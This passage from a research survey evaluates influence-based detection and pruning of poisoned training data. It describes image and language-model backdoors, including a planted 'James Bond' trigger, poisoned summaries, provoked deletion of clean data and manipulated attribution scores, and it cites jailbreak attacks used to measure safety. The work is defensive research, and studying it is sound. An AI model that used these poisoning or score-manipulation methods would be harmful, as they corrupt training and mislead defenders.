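Newer evidence also suggests that filtering alone may not be enough. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoning that survives a range of defences that filter or rewrite the training data, though none of those defences used influence scores.

### Provoking the defender to delete useful data

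An attacker may want to damage the model in general instead of causing one error. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed how the removal loop could help such an attacker, using the image backdoor that makes the model classify cars as dogs. If the trigger appears on a real dog, the model becomes more confident in its correct answer, and the poisons form a heavy upper tail just as they would for a target. A defender who mistook this dog for a target would delete data until the model misclassified the dog.

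The losses were severe. The table shows how much clean data the loop deleted and by how many percentage points clean accuracy fell.

| Trigger | Clean data removed, GAS | Accuracy lost, GAS | Clean data removed, GAS-L | Accuracy lost, GAS-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One changed pixel | 45.8% | 14.8 | 44.9% | 15.4 |
| Four changed pixels | 51.3% | 20.9 | 37.0% | 9.5 |
| Faint noise | 34.4% | 11.8 | 28.3% | 6.2 |

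When the trigger was on a car, as in the original attack, the loop removed almost no clean data. The dog images usually had lower anomaly scores than the cars, but Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that a dog could pass for a target in 5% to 20% of cases, depending on the trigger. An attacker could therefore keep trying with different images. The real losses could also be larger than those in the table, because they used a faster version of the loop that scored the data only once. The full loop would have taken too long with so many deletions.

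Checking the suspected target's true label prevents this attack, because the check shows that the model's answer is correct. A defender who starts from a confirmed error has already made that check. But an attacker could report an ordinary mistake as the result of poisoning, and the loop might then delete many clean examples.

Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest capping how much data the loop can remove, with human review once it reaches the cap. This would limit the damage. The defender can apply the cap to each target or to all targets together, and can use the largest plausible share of poisons in the data as a starting point for setting it. Instead of asking for a review, the defender can end the loop early and delete only the examples with sufficiently unusual scores, even if the prediction hasn't changed.

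Their results suggest that the cap needn't be very precise. In the worst ordinary case of the image backdoor, the loop removed about 3% of the training set, including the poisons, whereas the provoked deletions took at least 28% of the clean data. Any cap between these values would have stopped the provoked deletions without interfering with the ordinary ones. Δ-Influence would need a higher cap, because it flagged up to about 9% of CIFAR-100 in normal operation. A capped defence also can't correct an attack that uses more poisons than the cap allows, so reaching the cap should not count as a successful defence.

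### Manipulating the scores themselves

Research on paying people for their data provides further evidence that attackers can raise the influence scores of the examples they plant. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, assume that a developer pays for the 100 most influential training examples for each test input. They found that slight alterations made examples appear in this top 100 between 1.9 and 6.4 times as often as before. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

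The gain was smaller for larger networks. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, altered images made up 0.9% of the training set, and their share of the top places rose from about 1% to at most 2.1%. One of the two methods exploited the tendency of outliers to have long gradients and therefore high influence. GAS removes the effect of gradient length, so it may resist this method better, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

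If a defender deletes a fixed number of examples, harmless planted examples with inflated scores could use up the deletions while the poisons stay in the data. The removal loop is less vulnerable to this because it continues until the error disappears. Wang and colleagues also prove, under assumptions that include bounded gradients and influence scores, that altering one example in a large training set only slightly changes the influence of any other example. The attack is therefore better suited to raising the scores of planted data than to making particular clean examples look like poisons.

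In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) studied a different threat, in which the person who trains the model is dishonest and the training data stays the same. For linear models on fixed image features, they picked training examples at random and tried to make each one the most influential by changing the model's parameters. This worked for 64% to 88% of the examples, depending on the dataset, and lowered accuracy by at most three points. They also proved that there are examples for which no choice of model can do this.

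An attacker who can only plant data doesn't have this power over the model. The result matters when a defender receives a model or its checkpoints from someone else, because similar accuracy doesn't rule out manipulated influence scores. Training a new model on the same data before scoring would remove this risk, but it requires another training run. Training shared between several parties is harder to protect. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) reports an attack in which a participant steers the scores without lowering the model's accuracy.

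Mathematical guarantees could in principle limit all such manipulation. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) calculates a range that must contain an example's influence for any sufficiently small shift in the training data. If the ranges of two examples don't overlap, which one has more influence is certain. But when this idea was applied directly to deep networks, the ranges were too wide to certify the order of any pair. The paper attributes this to the usual way of measuring distance between gradients, which lets small shifts in rarely used directions change the scores greatly, and proposes a different measure to counteract it.

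## Does the method carry over to language models?

Most tests of influence-based pruning have used image classifiers. The main exception is Hammoudeh and Lowd's 2022 text attack on RoBERTa-base, where the removal loop with GAS deleted 99.6% of the 50 poisons and 0.02% of the 67,349 clean film-review phrases. RoBERTa is a language model, but in this test it only chose between two labels, so the influence score did not need the changes it needs for models that write text.

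### What changes when the output is text

The target is now an unwanted response y\* to a prompt x\*. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the loss is a sum over the T tokens:

$$L(x,y;\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The gradient is a sum over tokens too, so the dot product adds up every pairing of a target token with a training token:

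$$\langle g_*,g_i\rangle=\sum_{s=1}^{T_*}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\langle g_{*,s},\,g_{i,t}\rangle$$

If the defender computes g\* on the response the model actually gave, a positive score still means that a training example pushes the model towards the error. But most tokens in an unwanted response are ordinary words, so part of the score will reflect grammar and topic. To reduce this effect, the defender can use only the tokens that carry the error, or average over many responses with the same fault. Averaging suits cases where the problem is a general pattern of behaviour rather than a single bad answer.

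Long examples also tend to have longer gradients. Suppose every token's gradient has length 1 and the tokens' gradients are perpendicular to one another. A clean example with a 400-token response then has a gradient of length 20. If its cosine with the target's gradient is 0.05, it scores 1.0 (leaving out the length of the target's gradient, which is the same for every example). A poison with a one-token response and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9, so it ranks lower.

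Dividing each gradient by the number of tokens overcorrects. A 400-token poison with a cosine of 0.9 would score 0.045, less than a one-token clean example with a cosine of 0.05. The cosine avoids both problems, but an attack that changes one word in a long response may be hard to find even with GAS. If a single token in a 100-token response carries the attack and the gradients of the other 99 are perpendicular to the target's, the cosine can't exceed 0.1.

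The number of parameters is the other obstacle. The studies below reduce the computation by computing gradients for only part of the network or by using small models. They also prune only fine-tuning data, because a fine-tuning run is short enough to repeat.

### Changing the prompt to expose a planted name

Jiawei Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, tested a backdoor in instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model on pairs of instructions and responses. The attacker replaces people's names in some examples with "James Bond" and labels those examples positive, whatever sentiment they express. The largest setup used T5-small and 50,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned.

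The attack had a modest effect. Across 32 test tasks, the share of positive predictions was 62.12% after fine-tuning on clean data and 64.36% after fine-tuning on poisoned data. The share rose more on some sentiment tasks, for instance from 41.60% to 52.20% on one set of film reviews. Accuracy on selected tasks was 56.52% for the clean, poisoned and pruned models, and 56.53% before any fine-tuning. Pruning did no visible harm, but this accuracy measure might not have detected any.

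To find the poisons, Li computes each training example's EK-FAC score averaged over a set of test prompts, then reverses the meaning of the prompts and computes the scores again. One version of the reversal adds "Sorry, NOT" at the start and "!!!" at the end. An ordinary example that made the answer to the original prompt more likely should make the same answer to the reversed prompt less likely, so its score should change sign. A poison's effect depends on the name, which is still in the prompt, so its score should stay strong and keep its sign.

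Δ-Influence reverses Li's rule and flags examples whose scores drop when the defender alters the target. The rules are compatible because distorting an image can destroy its link to the poison, whereas Li's changes leave the trigger in place and alter everything else. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure which kind of change they have made.

With a single transformation, the method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisons (3.5% precision). Random flagging would have given about 2% if, as it seems, the examples came from the full set. Li also chose the 100 test prompts with the highest concentration of trigger words, although the paper describes the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attack. A defender who starts from observed errors may already have such prompts, but one screening a dataset won't.

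Combining six transformations worked much better in a smaller test with 1,000 film-review sentences, 33 of them poisons. One rule flags the examples whose scores vary most between transformations. Its reported precision of 66% and recall of 100% imply that it flagged all 33 poisons and 17 clean sentences. A stricter rule, which flags only examples that look suspicious under several kinds of transformation, found about 30 poisons and flagged no clean sentences. These figures and the 3.5% apparently come from different set-ups, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra transformations helped.

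The reasoning behind the first rule is also hard to reconcile with the original idea. If poisons keep the same score when the prompt changes, their scores should vary least. The six transformations include paraphrases, which don't reverse the meaning, so the scores of clean examples should keep their sign under some transformations and change sign under others.

Li deleted the 50 flagged examples, 5% of the data, and fine-tuned again for ten epochs. The share of positive predictions returned to roughly the clean model's level. Li did not compare this with deleting 50 random examples.

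In a second attack, the model had to write text. Li fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after changing 1% of the training examples to contain "James Bond" and the response "James Bond always wins." Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. After Li deleted those 100 and retrained, the model no longer gave the planted response, and its accuracy was unchanged.

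GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so roughly 60 of the 75 poisons must have remained. The deletion still stopped the attack completely, which is surprising because the remaining poisons all taught the same response to the same name. The deleted poisons may have been the most effective ones, as in the Witches' Brew tests, but the result could also depend on the training run. Li didn't compare it with deleting 100 random examples.

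Two smaller results fit the earlier evidence. None of the 1,000 highest-loss examples in the sentiment attack was a poison, which agrees with Hammoudeh and Lowd's finding that models learn poisons early and well. On a third model, TinyLlama-1.1B, a simple threshold on the influence scores caught every poison, but its precision was 5.9%. Since 5% of the data was poisoned, the threshold must have flagged about 85% of the training set.

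The ensemble takes a lot of compute. Scoring 1,000 examples under six transformations took up to four hours on one A100, even with T5-small. At that rate, 50,000 examples would take more than eight days, though some of the work wouldn't grow with the dataset.

### Poisoned summaries

The attacks that Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) studied in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* have no trigger and no single target. The attacker alters summaries in the fine-tuning data so that the model, when given ordinary documents, reverses their sentiment, adds toxic language, changes facts or skews how it portrays social groups. Thota and Nilizadeh fine-tuned nine models, from T5-small to Vicuna-13B, on six datasets. In the main detection test, 10% of the examples were poisons, or 500 to 3,000 depending on the size of the fine-tuning set.

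They score examples with DataInf, which replaces the inverse Hessian with a formula it can evaluate layer by layer in one pass. They average each example's influence over 1,000 clean validation documents, rank the examples by absolute value and keep the top 20% as candidates. Unlike a method that starts with a known error, this one measures influence on good summaries, and it ignores the sign, so a very helpful example can rank as high as a poisoned one. A second stage therefore checks the candidates for particular faults, for example with a classifier that compares the sentiment of the summary with that of the document.

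For BART-Large, a summarisation model, the top 20% contained 86% of the sentiment poisons and 78% of the bias poisons. In the sentiment attack, poisons made up about 43% of these candidates, compared with 10% of the whole set, and the second stage raised the precision to 95%. Influence narrowed the search considerably, but much of the identification depended on the classifiers. Thota and Nilizadeh don't report how well the classifiers would have done on the full dataset.

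The reported recall of 93% for the sentiment attack on BART-Large can't be right as the paper defines it, because only 86% of the poisons were among the candidates. If the 93% covers only the poisons among the candidates, the overall recall would be about 80%.

Thota and Nilizadeh prefer gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the flagged examples without a full retraining. They compare it with pruning and retraining, and with a version that uses TracIn to find the examples. They report how much of the original behaviour each method restored on held-out documents, but not attack success rates before and after. They measure task performance with ROUGE-1, the word overlap between the model's summaries and reference summaries. The table averages results over nine models and six datasets with 10% of the data poisoned.

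| Method | Behaviour restored | Change in ROUGE-1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete flagged examples and retrain | 100% | 0.000 | 18 minutes |
| DataInf, then gradient ascent | 85.3% | −0.004 | 14 minutes |
| TracIn, then gradient ascent | 68.0% | −0.012 | 35 minutes |

Pruning and retraining worked best and took only four minutes longer than gradient ascent. But its 100% result may have been assumed rather than measured. Thota and Nilizadeh call this method an upper bound, and it would be surprising if every attack disappeared completely when detection had missed some of the poisons. Gradient ascent saves more time on larger models, where it takes about eight minutes and retraining takes several hours.

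The comparison with TracIn doesn't show that DataInf ranks poisons better, because Thota and Nilizadeh report how much behaviour the TracIn version restored but not its precision or recall. Neither the DataInf score nor the TracIn score divides gradients by their length, a step that made a large difference in the RoBERTa test.

In another test, the attacker spread the poisons evenly across high, medium and low influence. Recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, but the share of behaviour restored fell only from 90.5% to 89.2%. The missed poisons probably did the least harm. This fits the evidence from images that a defender does not need to find every poison. However, the 90.5% is hard to reconcile with the 85.3% in the main comparison, because both are averages over the same models and datasets with 10% of the data poisoned.

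### Unsafe behaviour from ordinary data

The most careful test of deletion, *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), involves no attacker. Fine-tuning on harmless-looking instructions can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. The paper searched Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples, for those responsible for this effect. Its targets were 43,469 unsafe responses from a separate dataset, SafeRLHF.

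They made the gradients small enough to store in three steps:

1. They computed gradients only in the last four blocks of Qwen 3 0.6B, a small language model. This avoids most of the backward pass.
2. They reduced each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix by random projection.
3. They approximated that matrix by the product of two lists of 32 numbers, u and v, so each layer needs 64 numbers instead of 1,024.

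The dot product of two examples can then be computed directly from these lists, with a sum over the layers ℓ:

$$s(z_i,z_*)=\sum_{\ell}\big(u_\ell^{i}\cdot u_\ell^{*}\big)\big(v_\ell^{i}\cdot v_\ell^{*}\big)$$

Reddy and colleagues grouped the unsafe responses into clusters and compared each training example with its nearest cluster, after correcting for gradient length. This method is close to GAS at a single checkpoint and doesn't use an inverse Hessian. Processing all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

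They deleted the highest-scoring 20%, or about 188,000 examples, and fine-tuned four models three times each. They measured safety with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The table gives the attack's average success rate. Every filter removed 20% of the data. The "judge" is a language model that rated each example's content for safety.

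| Model | Full data | Random deletion | Judge | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

For the three small models, random deletion didn't help, so the improvement came from the choice of which examples to delete. The evidence is weaker for the 8B model, because random deletion accounts for two of the 4.7 points. Reddy and colleagues report a 22% improvement for Qwen, but this is relative to the starting rate, and the absolute drop is 10.7 percentage points.

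Capability changed little. On GSM8K, accuracy went from 33.4% to 32.6% for the small Llama, from 35.2% to 36.7% for Olmo and from 68.5% to 67.5% for the 8B Llama. Qwen rose from 52.6% to 58.1%, but its results on the full data varied widely between runs.

The models were still far from safe after pruning. ActorBreaker, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation, succeeded 41.7% to 47.0% of the time before pruning and 36.3% to 43.3% afterwards. Pruning by gradient score weakened the models' general tendency to comply with harmful requests, whereas pruning nearly eliminated the error in the best results against planted backdoors.

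These findings seem to conflict with those of Luo and colleagues, who found that deleting influential examples changed refusal no more reliably than deleting random ones. How much data was deleted may explain some of the difference, since Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5% of theirs. When Reddy and colleagues deleted 5% of the data for the small Llama, GCG's success rate fell from 38.0% to 35.0%, which is within the noise of three runs. It fell to 33.7% with 10% deleted and 30.3% with 20% deleted, but rose to 39.0% with 40% deleted.

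The return at 40% suggests that the filter eventually deletes examples that help the model stay safe. Even at 20%, it removed about 40% of two subsets that teach models how to handle harmful requests. One deleted example was a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Refusals may rank highly because they share a topic with the unsafe responses, even though they teach the opposite behaviour.

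Reddy and colleagues also ran a test closer to tracing a known error. Fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They took harmful answers from two such models and checked whether 6,000 insecure code examples had higher gradient similarity to those answers than 6,000 matched secure examples did. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model but only 0.604 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

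The scores depended heavily on which model computed the gradients. Before the insecure fine-tuning, the same Mistral model scored 0.431. When the fine-tuned Qwen model processed Mistral's harmful answers, the score was 0.247, so secure examples usually ranked above insecure ones. A defender tracing a planted error should therefore use the affected model, even though a small unrelated model was good enough for filtering Tulu 3. The models in this test had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, whereas in a real investigation all the candidates come from the training set. Reddy and colleagues also didn't delete the insecure examples from a mixed dataset and retrain.

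### Preference data and the role of the Hessian

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, provide a second case without an attacker. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on about 8,500 pairs of summaries to make a reward model, which learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Human preference labels are often noisy, and they aimed to delete the examples that hurt accuracy on 100 validation pairs. They trained only added weights, 0.12% of the total, and computed the influence function for those weights alone, solving for the inverse Hessian iteratively.

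Deleting the worst 10% of training examples and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. Using the plain gradient dot product to choose which examples to delete worked about as well as choosing them at random.

The dot product was better at finding helpful examples. Deleting the 30% it rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while deleting the influence function's top 30% left accuracy at roughly 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that harmful examples lie where the loss curves steeply, which would make the inverse Hessian matter more for them. But Reddy and colleagues found harmful examples without a Hessian. Their score corrects for gradient length, unlike Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's dot product. This could explain the difference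 in results, but the tasks and targets also differ. Neither study tested both the inverse Hessian and the gradient-length correction on the same data.

### How far the results support pruning

The table compares what each test started from and whether it included the controls that a judgement about pruning needs.

| Test | Starting point for the scores | Planted poisons? | Random deletion as a control? |
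|---|---|---|---|
| Text attack on RoBERTa | One known misclassified review | Yes | No |
| Li | Test prompts, in one case chosen by trigger words | Yes | No |
| Thota and Nilizadeh | Clean validation documents | Yes | No |
| Reddy and colleagues | Unsafe responses from another dataset | No | Yes |
| Fein and Aranguiz-Dias | Validation pairs | No | Yes |

Only the RoBERTa test matches the defender's position exactly, starting from one observed error caused by an attack, but its model didn't generate text. The tests that compared pruning with random deletion had no attacker. Together, these tests make it plausible that pruning would work against poisoned fine-tuning data, because influence scores can find planted examples in text and deleting high-scoring examples can change a model's behaviour. Li's test on GSM8K and Thota and Nilizadeh's retraining results combine these two steps on models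 that generate text, but neither study checked whether deleting random examples would have had the same effect.

Panda and colleagues also tested detection by ranking poisoned instructions planted in a small fine-tuning set for Llama-3.1-8B. The poisons made the model negative about a topic such as Joe Biden. Their method found more of the poisons than an existing gradient-similarity method did, and its scores varied less. They didn't test whether deleting the flagged instructions would have corrected the model.

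None of these studies prunes pretraining data, the far larger body of text on which a language model first learns. Li notes that influence functions with EK-FAC have been feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters, and the method that Reddy and colleagues simplified has reached 70 billion. But besides scoring the data, a defender would have to repeat the pretraining, possibly several times, to confirm that a deletion worked.

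The ranking would also have to be more precise. Reddy and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisons needed to compromise a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so poisons make up a smaller share of a larger set. The RoBERTa test wrongly deleted 0.02% of the clean examples, which was about 13 phrases. At the same rate, 200,000 clean documents would be deleted from a set of one billion. Losing them might not hurt accuracy, but a person couldn't inspect them all to find out whether there had been an attack.
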